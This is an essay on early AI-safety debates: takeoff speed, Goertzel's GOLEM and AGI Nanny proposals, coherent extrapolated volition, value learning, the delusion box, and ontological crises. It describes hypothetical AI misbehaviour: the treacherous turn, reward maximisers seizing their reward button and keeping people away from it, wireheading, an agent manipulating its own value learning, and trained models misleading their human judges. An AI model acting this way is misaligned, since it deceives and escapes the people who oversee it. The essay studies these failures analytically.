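In 2010 Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not confidently estimate its odds. He considered it very unlikely until some AGI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that level to be fairly gradual, so people would have a warning. Karnofsky also doubted that the jump would be sudden, and he based a different safety proposal on that doubt. By 2012 Goertzel had written an article on why an intelligence explosion was probable, so his disagreement with the institute was more about what an explosion would lead to than about whether one would happen.

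The fullest argument about speed was between Hanson and Yudkowsky in late 2008. Both expected intelligent machines to transform the world. They disagreed about whether a single project could start with a tiny share of the world's resources and overtake everyone else within days or weeks.

Hanson based his argument on the history of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every 900 years or so under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. If another transition of similar size came, the economy might double every few weeks. He therefore thought change could be fast, but he expected many people and firms to share in it, because innovations leak and each producer gains by specialising and buying the rest from others. He also thought useful intelligence consists mostly of a great many separate pieces of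 knowledge, and that one team with a clever design would not have them all.

Yudkowsky thought the historical growth rates came from processes that lacked the crucial feedback. Natural selection improved brains, but those brains did not change how natural selection worked. People later accumulated science and tools, but went on thinking with much the same brains. An AI that rewrote its own code would be changing the thing that made the improvements, so he saw no reason to expect the old growth rates to continue.

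Near the end of their debate, in a post called *What Core Argument?*, Hanson tried to summarize Yudkowsky's argument that a machine can change all of its code, that its rate of improvement rises as it gets smarter, and that whatever grows faster must eventually win. Hanson agreed that a machine with a large enough advantage in growth could go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in days, but he asked why anyone should expect the advantage to be that large.

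A simple equation shows what this depends on. Let I be the machine's intelligence on some scale, and suppose that

dI/dt = cI^a

The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent a describes how strongly the machine's present intelligence speeds up its next improvement. This is an illustration, and nobody has measured a for a real self-improving machine. With c = 1 and a starting intelligence of 1, the results are:

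| Exponent | Intelligence at time t | At t = 0.9 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.1 | 36 |
| a = 1 | e^t | 2.5 | about 22,000 |
| a = 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | none: infinite at t = 1 |

When a is below 1, the machine keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate declines, so it falls further and further behind exponential growth. At exactly 1, the growth is exponential. Above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. Before then, a real machine would run short of energy, hardware or something else the equation leaves out.

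The exponent alone does not settle the dispute. If one unit of time is a day, a = 1/2 means a 36-fold increase in ten days, which is probably too fast for any government to respond to. If the unit is a decade, even a = 2 leaves ten years to respond. The value of a also depends on the scale chosen for intelligence. If we measure intelligence by the logarithm of I, exponential growth becomes a straight line and the exponent changes from 1 to 0. The exponent has a definite value only for something measurable, such as the speed at which the machine writes working software. Hanson's main objection is to the equation's other assumption, that the machine improves by its own efforts. If it has to buy or copy most improvements from outside, the variable I should represent the whole economy, and no single project gets far ahead of the others.

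Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which MIRI reprinted in the same book as the 2008 posts and a second debate that the two men held in 2011. He asked what returns a mind gets when it reinvests its gains in further thinking, and compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to k more of the same size. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, counting the first, and then the process dies out. If k stays at 1 or above, the total has no such limit.

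Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Brain size more than tripled in the few million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and people gained science and engineering, which chimpanzees lack. Selection pressure had apparently not grown enormously in that time, so he inferred that returns to better brains had not been falling sharply. This is reasonable evidence against a ceiling just above chimpanzee level. It is weaker evidence about k, because evolution improved those brains rather than the brains redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky presented measuring these returns as an open research problem, a more modest position than many of his supporters took on Goertzel's blog.

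### From takeoff to extinction

Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to end well if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proved so. He thought the odds depended on many features of the system, which researchers would identify by experimenting with early AGIs.

A reader of the 2012 dialogue thought the case could be made in four sentences: (1) a hard takeoff quickly gives an AI enormous power; (2) its goals become fixed during the takeoff; (3) if those goals leave out anything important to humans, the result will be horrible; and (4) an AI will not arrive at human values unless someone programs them in precisely. The reader considered only the first speculative. Another reader pointed out that the other three had no strong technical support either, and that many people believe a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise moral truths.

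The demand for precision is the most important of these claims, because it implies that an imperfect AGI would be fatal. If an AGI's goals included people's survival and freedom but left out the beauty of wild places, the outcome would be a real loss, though not extinction. If the goals included only survival, a powerful optimiser might keep everyone alive but locked in cells. The harm depends on what the designers leave out and how far the system will go for small gains. A proof of Friendliness would be one way to rule out the bad cases, but Goertzel could reasonably ask why it should be the only way.

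Some defenders argued that uncertainty itself was a reason to hold back. A sceptic on LessWrong compared this with the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change. Weitzman found that if the right probability distribution was itself uncertain, the probability of extreme losses shrank so slowly as the losses grew larger that the expected loss was infinite. The writer Jim Manzi objected that such reasoning would justify unlimited spending against any imaginable disaster, and the sceptic thought the same objection applied to the argument about AGI.

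Another commenter gave a better argument, which does not rest on ignorance. If future generations count, even a small probability of extinction outweighs very large losses today. But the same reasoning applies to other extinction risks, some of which AGI might reduce. The argument therefore supports serious effort on safety, but not a ban on building AGI until it is proved safe.

### Can anyone prove it, and would the proof help?

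Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He also thought that such a proof, if it existed, might be about the wrong thing.

The claim that proof is infeasible is based on limited computing power. Goertzel thought an AGI could be proved never to stray far from its original goal only if it had vastly more computing power than anyone could afford. A realistic AGI would have to take shortcuts, and he strongly suspected that these would make it fundamentally unpredictable. He cited neuroscience and his own design work in support.

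Some properties of an unpredictable program can still be proved. Nobody can foresee each move of a strong chess program, yet a programmer can prove that it will only make legal ones. Whether safety can be proved in the same way depends on whether a program can check it at each step, as it can with legality, or whether safety depends on long chains of consequences in the outside world. Goertzel had good reason to think that it depends on such consequences. Some of his critics shared his doubts about complete proofs. One wrote that nobody had ever formally proved anything so complex, and that the proof would be as likely to contain errors as the program. The commenter still wanted researchers to work towards proof, since there are many degrees of rigour between a full proof and mere hope.

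The second objection would apply even if mathematicians overcame the first. A proof shows that a system will pursue some precise goal G, given certain assumptions. Goertzel doubted that anyone could define "safety" or "Friendliness" precisely enough to serve as G. The assumptions might also be wrong. He remarked, half in jest, that no proof could rule out aliens who were waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before eating it. A proof about a physical computer also depends on the current understanding of physics, which has changed radically before.

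The aliens would threaten humanity under any policy, so they are not an argument against proof in particular. The difficulty with G is serious, and Goertzel's approach has its main advantage over a proof there, because experimenters can often recognise bad behaviour that their definition failed to rule out, as in the AGISim test with the blocks.

Goertzel had nevertheless designed an architecture that he thought might lead to a provably safe AGI. GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, separates the program that acts in the world from the components that determine whether to replace it. One component searches for better programs. Another uses the record of past events to predict what would happen if each candidate were installed. A third scores the predicted worlds against the original goal, which stays the same however much the acting program changes. The system installs a new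 program only if it scores higher than the current one.

These predictions would take an enormous amount of computation. If GOLEM considered 1,000 candidates and imagined 1,000 possible futures for each, it would have to simulate a million histories of the world before a single upgrade, and each would have to include the effects of a program that might be cleverer than the predictor. A mistaken prediction could lead GOLEM to adopt a program that later undermined the goal. Goertzel called the design "horribly computationally inefficient" and did not know whether anyone could ever build it. He still thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public. Muehlhauser agreed that GOLEM was an AI safety idea.

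### Artificial toddlers and the AGI Nanny

Goertzel wanted researchers to use ordinary science instead. They would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, video game characters and robot butlers, and study both how they thought and how ethically they behaved. They would use the results to develop a theory of AGI and its ethics. Humanity would then know far more than it did in 2010, and would decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, to pause, or to build what Goertzel called an AGI Nanny.

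Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, reached a similar view for different reasons. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Muehlhauser suggested speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research. Wang replied that people without the right idea of what AGI is and how to build it are very unlikely to know how to make it safe. He expected that "to control their experience will probably be the main approach", much as parents and schools do with children, though he added that even this could not guarantee safety. He also said that most AGI researchers did not accept the Friendly AI approach and had not bothered to criticise it. Legg had made the same objection in 2008. Some readers answered that even if the institute could contribute nothing useful, researchers who saw the danger could at least avoid hurrying towards it.

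The Nanny would be an AGI that watched over humanity and stopped AGI or other technologies from going wrong while people prepared for something more powerful. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that its builders would probably first have to solve the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable through radical self-modification. Goertzel disagreed, since he thought people could build a Nanny well above human intelligence without designing it to rewrite itself radically. Muehlhauser answered that, if Omohundro was right, an advanced AI would want to improve itself whatever its designers intended.

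Goertzel's version avoids part of the problem if the restriction on self-modification holds. But a Nanny able to stop every dangerous project on earth would have to be extremely powerful, and people might be unable to correct a mistake in its instructions. So it would need a good definition of its task from the start, and Goertzel thought nobody could write one. He would have to rely on the earlier experiments with toddlers and butlers to have taught the Nanny well enough.

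That raises the plan's most difficult question, which is whether researchers can learn from a weak system how a strong one will behave. In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to succeed. If a sincerely kind AGI and one that is only waiting would behave equally well in the laboratory, good behaviour there is no evidence of which kind the researchers have built, however often they observe it.

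In *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) replied that researchers could study treachery in AIs below human level. They could find out under what conditions agents turn on their makers, and whether a closer relationship makes this less likely. Such research would help if a weak agent deceived its trainers clumsily, because they would see that the problem exists and could try out remedies. If no weak agent did so, they would learn much less and could not easily rule out the danger, because the skill to hide a plan may appear only at a higher level of ability.

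Some LessWrong readers thought the experiments were too dangerous, since an AGI might begin a hard takeoff during a test run. Goertzel's main defence was that he expected progress to be gradual up to human level, so the argument about speed matters as much to his programme as to the Scary Idea. Another reader warned that too little rigour would lead to disaster, but too much would let a less careful project finish first. The reader complained that defenders of the institute had considered only the probability of success and ignored how long success would take.

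Goertzel's later work gives a small example of what such experiments can teach. In a 2026 podcast debate, Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he described OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a large language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misinterpreted what its user wanted, and it occasionally broke itself by editing its code. After seeing these failures, his team had it make a copy of itself and test each change on the copy first. This is similar to GOLEM's method but simpler and more practical. Goertzel said, however, that these systems are not intelligent enough to be dangerous in themselves.

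### What Goertzel changed his mind about

In the 2015 review, Goertzel listed six beliefs he attributed to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their institutes. He tended to agree with four: that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a very likely path to it, that their development would be hard to predict, and that a human-level AGI free to modify itself would probably eventually abandon its original human-friendly goals. He partly agreed that its new goals would have little in common with human values. He rejected the conclusion that this would quite likely end the human race, since advanced AGIs might, for instance, go elsewhere and leave people alone.

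In 2010 Goertzel had mainly disputed whether an AGI's values would go wrong, but by 2015 he expected its goals to change and disputed whether the change would be a disaster. He drew on the idea of "open-ended intelligence", from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process of self-organisation and growth that is not directed at any goal fixed in advance. On this view, a mind that revises its goals is developing normally, as a child does. Goertzel added that in a struggle between AGIs, those that cared only about creating powerful successors would probably beat those that tried to preserve their utility functions. He meant this as a criticism of Omohundro, but it is also a reason for concern, because an AGI that insisted on preserving its concern for people would be at the same disadvantage.

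Goertzel had also changed his mind about Bostrom. His 2010 essay named Bostrom, along with Hanson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among the experts who rejected the Scary Idea. In 2015 he called Bostrom's book a more rigorous presentation of it, while noting that Bostrom never wrote that doom was probable. He also raised a new political objection to the tightly controlled international project Bostrom had imagined, which might employ only a single scientist. Goertzel preferred open-source development that anyone could join. He admitted that people with bad aims could copy open code, but thought the benefit of insights from around the world outweighed that risk.

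Goertzel's 2025 essay, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He repeated that nobody builds random minds and that "might kill everyone" does not imply "almost certainly will". His new evidence was that training can meaningfully influence how large language models behave. He took this as a hint that machines can learn values and as a sign that intelligence and values are not independent.

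The first inference is reasonable but limited, and the second is weaker. If developers can train similar models to behave well or badly, then ability and values can vary separately, which is roughly what the orthogonality thesis claims. Goertzel's better point is that safety depends on which combinations of ability and values people are likely to produce. A reader also noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had made a narrower claim than the one Goertzel attacked, since they were writing about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

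In the 2025 essay, Goertzel hopes that thousands or millions of people will share control over AGI, and warns that fear may lead to a small elite controlling it. He does not mention the AGI Nanny, and a single guardian with power over everyone's technology seems hard to reconcile with shared control.

He has moved closer to Yudkowsky's view on takeoff. In the debate with Shapira, he expected human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months after that. He said the increase would take that long, rather than a week, only if the AGI was cautious about altering its own machinery. He declined to estimate the probability of doom when asked, offering π per cent instead.

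Goertzel has also returned to the mathematics of stable goals. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) gives an AGI an additional goal about how its own goals should develop. The paper uses the contraction mapping theorem, which shows that a repeated process settles down if each step brings every two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. If each rewrite halves the distance between the present goals and a stable set, ten rewrites leave less than a thousandth of the original distance. The theorem does not show that the resulting goals are good for people. Goertzel also set out conditions under which goals would change at a moderate pace, so he has not given up the idea that they should develop.

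By 2026 he believed he had a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate as it improved itself. He had also tried to show that an AGI with bad values would become kind, but could not convince himself. The argument for stability applies only to systems intelligent enough to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not extend it to an AGI at roughly human level, partly because nobody has a workable formal model of the human world. He also considers the years between the first such AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, because rival governments may be racing to strengthen their own systems.

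## What goals should the machine have?

An argument that an AGI would keep its goals is useful only if the goals are worth keeping. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought choosing those goals was harder than keeping a goal fixed through self-modification, which he then called relatively straightforward in theory, but easier than designing a goal system that would not wipe out humanity by accident. A project could still fail to choose good goals even if it solved every other problem.

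Most of the community thought the obvious approach, writing down a list of good things and having the machine promote them, would fail.

### Why a list would not be enough

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky defines the difficulty of specifying an AI's goals by the amount of information they require. He claims that if programmers had to finish an AI that could never consult people again, its utility function would have to contain a great deal of information for the AI to behave even acceptably, and no short formula would do. LessWrong's older wiki entry of the same title borrows the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which begins with life, consciousness, activity, health and strength.

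When people ask for something, they leave out most of what they care about. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that makes chosen outcomes more probable. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't run into a burning building to save their elderly mother, so they set the pump to favour futures in which their mother is far from the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far away, which fulfils the request without saving her.

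The story depends on how much the pump changes the odds. Suppose a firefighter has a 10 per cent chance of carrying her out, and the chance of such an explosion is one in a million. If the pump made the explosion 1,000 times more likely relative to the rescue, there would still be 100 rescues for every explosion. The danger comes from a device that shifts the odds much further than that towards exactly what its owner specified, and the community expected a superintelligence to be such a device.

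Yudkowsky also argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the result. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would each destroy most of the future's expected value. For example, suppose a machine plans the next 10,000 days of someone's life, and its designers have told it everything that makes a day good except that people get bored of repetition. The best day it can arrange scores 10. It could also arrange 10,000 different days that score 8 on average. Under its utility function, repeating the best day scores 100,000 and the varied life scores 80,000, so it repeats the best day.

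Now suppose each repetition is worth half as much to the person as the one before. The repeated days are then worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never adds up to more than 20, while the varied life is still worth 80,000. Because the designers forgot one value, the person lost more than 99.9 per cent of what was available.

The loss is this large because repetition makes everything else in the day worth less. Where values add up, leaving one out may do less harm. Yudkowsky himself used a sum to criticise lists of moral principles, supposing that human psychology has some 245 components and that ten commandments capture the first ten. A machine that maximised those ten would disregard the other 235. The harm depends on whether the machine can raise the ten without lowering the rest. A powerful one often could not, because all the components compete for the same time, space and materials.

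Like Goertzel, Hanson doubted that value is so fragile. In the surviving comments on *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he wrote that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky only because people judge it by the values evolution gave them.

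Another commenter brought up IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. The commenter argued that engineers who lost all the parts could build a working replacement knowing only that the aim was to win at chess, so human values might also be details that serve some simpler aim. Someone replied that if Deep Blue enjoyed those 8,000 things for their own sake, it would have no reason to trade them for chess wins. The reply is right about people. Natural selection may have produced parental love because it spreads genes, but few parents would exchange a child for more copies of their DNA.

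### Coherent extrapolated volition

If people can't write out what they value, a machine might work it out by studying them. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004 as coherent extrapolated volition. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's *volition*, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

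The AI would model people's minds and work out how their wishes would change under four conditions:

1. *They knew more.* Fred learns the facts and asks for box B.
2. *They thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks thinks for another week and finds a much simpler way.
3. *They were more the people they wished they were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. His real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Without the hatred, he would be horrified at the idea.
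4. *They had grown up farther together.* The model includes people's influence on one another, since nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then look for agreement among the extrapolated wishes. A strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI more cautious. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

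These should weaken a wish to make something happen much more than a wish to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's very distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

Within two days of finishing a draft, Yudkowsky decided he had confused two purposes. He had partly been describing a pleasant world to live in, when CEV was meant only as an "initial dynamic", a procedure for asking humanity what to build. Humanity's answer might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. He no longer wanted to build in rules such as the one about cheesecake unless the initial procedure needed them. For the same reason, he refused to add a bill of rights. He guessed he would get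 at least three wrong if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, and expected humanity's extrapolated wishes to supply a better list.

If the wishes were too chaotic, the AI was supposed to stop and call a programmer, or shut down. Yudkowsky also considered a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He admitted that this was hard to set up safely, since someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might well have vetoed it.

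### Would the wishes agree, and whose are they?

Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which knowledge would remove. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the goodwill of someone like Gandhi extends to everybody and adds up. If humanity still had no coherent wishes, he wanted the AI to report this rather than force an answer. The programmers might then try a few other reasonable definitions of "want", but he thought trying sixteen to find one they liked would be gerrymandering.

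This makes the proposal safer but may limit how much it can achieve. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. Such agreement could support what Yudkowsky called emergency first aid for civilisation, but it would not settle how people who value tradition and people who value freedom should share a planet if they still disagreed after learning all the facts.

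The AI also needs a starting list of people whose wishes it will extrapolate. Yudkowsky chose everyone alive and left them to decide whether to include chimpanzees. He defended this choice by imagining Al-Qaeda programmers who were honestly afraid of making a mistake. He would advise them to consult all of humanity, and he thought he should follow the same advice. But he accepted that CEV could go badly. If 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. One questioner found this disturbing and suggested giving each individual control over their own life. Yudkowsky replied that people could later switch from a collective procedure to individual control, but never the other way round.

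The two problems are connected, because it matters less whose wishes count if everyone's would end up the same. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that if people in reasonably good conditions reliably came to understand what is good and were motivated to pursue it, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future. Anyone who doubts that a dictator would do so should also doubt that CEV's extrapolated people would agree on much.

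Philosophers had long studied a simpler version of Yudkowsky's idea, the ideal-advisor theory, which holds that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. In 1994 David Sobel argued that no such advisor could make this judgment. To compare a monk's life with a rock musician's, the advisor would have to experience both, but living one changes how the other looks, so the verdict may depend on which came first. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear which of these selves should judge. Sobel also worried that someone who had known every possible life might see an ordinary one as we see life after severe brain damage, and might think their original self better off dead.

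CEV partly answers Sobel's problems. Yudkowsky would count a verdict that depended on the order of experiences as spread, and the AI would leave that choice open. A recommendation to die would come from a very distant self and call for drastic action, so the AI would give it little weight under his rule about cheesecake, if that rule survived into the final design. In both cases the AI does less, so if such problems are common, CEV would produce few instructions.

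In 2010 Goertzel proposed *coherent aggregated volition*, an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that omits the extrapolation. The AI starts from people's current goals and beliefs and looks for a single set that is consistent, compact, supported by evidence, and as close as possible to what people already hold. LessWrong's *Value learning* lists both proposals, along with another variant called coherent blended volition.

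Suppose 60 of a town's 100 people want to ban a medicine because they wrongly believe it causes blindness. Both CEV and Goertzel's method would drop the ban. If the 60 instead wanted to keep out newcomers simply because they disliked them, no evidence would conflict with that wish, so Goertzel's method would probably keep it unless it contradicted the town's other goals. CEV would consider whether the 60 wished they were less hostile. Goertzel's method requires far less guesswork about hypothetical minds, but it is more likely to preserve the moral mistakes of its time.

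### An agent that learns its goal

Neither proposal came with an algorithm. In August 2011 several of the people working on the problem presented papers at the fourth AGI conference. Yudkowsky restated his case there in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, and Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value*, gave a formula for an agent that does not know its utility function and has to learn it. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

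Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a. U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given that history. The agent scores each possible history with every candidate and weights each score by the candidate's probability given that history.

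*Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may want it at work or at home. Suppose the drone's evidence so far gives "work" a probability of 0.7 and "home" 0.3. The right delivery scores 1 and the wrong one 0. The drone can also phone the customer, who will answer truthfully, but the delay lowers the score by 0.05.

| Action | Score if "work" is right | Score if "home" is right | Expected score |
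|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to work | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fly home | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Phone first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The drone phones without needing to be programmed to be considerate, because asking is worthwhile whenever it would lose less by calling than the 0.3 it would otherwise expect to lose.

However, the formula doesn't specify human values. The designers still have to supply P(U | h), the rule for turning evidence into beliefs about what is right, and a bad rule gives the agent a reason to manipulate what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when this happens for some types of agent. In the drone's case, suppose the office is so far away that a correct delivery there scores only 0.6, and that calls carry no penalty. Phoning the customer then has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.72. The drone could instead phone a flatmate who always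 says "home". If its learning rule treats any such answer as conclusive, it expects a score of 1 from this call, so it phones the flatmate.

A drone that applied Bayes' theorem correctly would account for the flatmate saying "home" in either case, so the call would leave its probabilities unchanged and gain it nothing. Applying the theorem correctly requires an accurate model of how each piece of evidence comes about, which is hard to guarantee when the evidence is human behaviour that the machine can influence. Armstrong gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem because it gains nothing by influencing which values it ends up with.

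### The delusion box

Dewey offered his agent as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a machine maximises a reward signal. Suppose the drone's customer presses a button to reward a good delivery. A Dewey agent with a sensible learning rule treats the press as evidence about what the customer wants. A reward maximiser gets the same reward if it causes the press itself, so it has reason to seize the button once it can, and then to keep the customer away from it. The LessWrong entry *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had already made this argument about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser.

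At the same 2011 conference, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the argument more precise. They gave an idealised agent a "delusion box", which stands between it and the world and can replace its observations with any others it chooses. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. If the box exists, the agent can set its reward permanently to the maximum of 1, so using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would receive full reward in every world without a box. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

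P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that earns an average reward of 0.8 from its intended task switches to the box by the time it is 83 per cent sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.5 switches by 67 per cent. A higher average reward delays the switch but can't prevent it, because the threshold stays below 100 per cent unless the average reward is at the maximum.

Ring and Orseau found the same weakness in an agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations and in one that tries to predict its next observation. The predictor can feed itself a monotonous signal and never be wrong. Both agents stop observing the real world when they deceive themselves, whereas the reward maximiser needs to falsify only its reward and can keep watching for threats. This difference matters a great deal if the environment can alter the agent's program. Ring and Orseau argued that, under reasonable conditions, a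 reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only a change to its code can lower its reward.

Only a knowledge-seeking agent would stop using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that this might be the best design for an AGI. Such an agent would pay attention to the real world, but its utility function contains nothing about people, so it might destroy a city to learn from it.

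### Hibbard's amendment

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had been criticising the Singularity Institute's ideas about Friendly AI since 2003 and CEV since 2005. In response to the delusion box, Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculate utility from the state of that model. He compared this to caring about his dogs, which he could not see as he wrote but believed were resting in the kitchen. He cared about the dogs themselves rather than any picture of them.

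In his main example, the world consists of three hidden switches that run through a repeating pattern of seven states, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that one switch goes wrong. The agent can see two of the switches. It scores 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it has to infer. It can also replace what it sees with signals of its own. If it does, it loses track of the pattern, since the chance that nothing has gone wrong after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Its guesses become less reliable and its expected score falls, so it leaves its observations alone.

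In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an annotated list of his work, Hibbard writes that this paper "solves" the problem of self-delusion, but he demonstrated the result with examples and did not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also noted that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model of the world no longer needs to observe it, so the agent has no particular reason to value accurate observations.

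The amendment also assumes that the agent can find the right object in its model. The agent's designers might specify "John Smith is healthy", and the agent would have to recognise John Smith and health among the structures it had learned. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, played down this difficulty, arguing that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like a man who shoots himself with a pistol he has mistaken for a hair dryer. That is true of models that are wrong about everyday things, but it is less reassuring when a model improves until it no longer contains the objects in the agent's original goal.

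### When the goal loses its meaning

The AI that had to keep a tank full of water lost its goal this way when it adopted a model containing only particles. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this kind of loss an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

An agent that cares only about its observations avoids this problem, because its sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejected that solution because a reward signal only stands in for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may deceive itself by manipulating the signal. Defining the goal in terms of a model of the world removes the agent's reason to do this, but the goal may no longer apply when the agent adopts a new model.

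De Blanc's method translates states of the new model into states of the old one. If U is the old model's utility function and φ is the map from new states to old ones, then the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The map may be uncertain and divide a new state between several old ones. To find φ, a program also constructs a map in the opposite direction, and adjusts both until the two models, when translated into each other, match as closely as possible in their predictions of the results of actions and the readings of sensors.

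He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map was:

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility |
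|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should go to the right end, as most people would expect. The result is less clear if the original goal was to stand on square 2. The same map gives the new square 2 a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, but the two models don't establish whether the designers would accept the middle square as half as good. The method preserves the structure of the agent's predictions, which matches what people care about only when the goal is tied to something as distinctive as the end of a corridor.

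De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. It also assigns every new state to some old one, so it would produce a translation even for a goal about something that turned out not to exist, whereas CEV was supposed to stop when it had no good answer. De Blanc hoped others would take up the problem and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

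### What later work kept

Researchers kept the idea that machines should learn values from people. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, written for MIRI's agenda of 2014, considered systems that learn from labelled examples and systems that model their operators' preferences. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots. They fit a reward model that gives each output a score, so that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

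1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the AI to produce outputs with high scores.

This answers part of the argument from complexity, because nobody has to write the list. Large language models have also learned from text much of what Yudkowsky thought no programmer could supply, and any of them could explain what is wrong with rescuing someone by explosion. But a system can describe human values accurately and still pursue something else.

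The method also lacks the most attractive feature of Dewey's agent. It usually produces a single estimate of what people want and trains the AI to maximise that estimate, so the AI, unlike the drone, has no built-in reason to ask when the estimate is uncertain. An answer that misleads the people judging it into approving it earns the same score as one that deserves their approval. This is a mild form of the delusion box, except that the AI alters the judges' observations instead of its own.

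The ontological problem has become harder in one respect. De Blanc assumed that programmers would write the first model by hand and attach a utility function to it. Today's systems learn their models from the start, and their developers only partly understand those models, so there is no well-understood first model from which to translate the utility function.

The claim that value is fragile has persisted. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) considers the view that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best achievable one, and that the rest fall far short even if they have impressive technology and are full of things people care about. The essay compares futures using a gamble with equal chances of the best future and early extinction. If that gamble is better than getting some other future for certain, the best future is more than twice as good as the other one. If the view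 is right, an AI could satisfy the people who trained it and still bring about a future less than half as good as the best achievable one.

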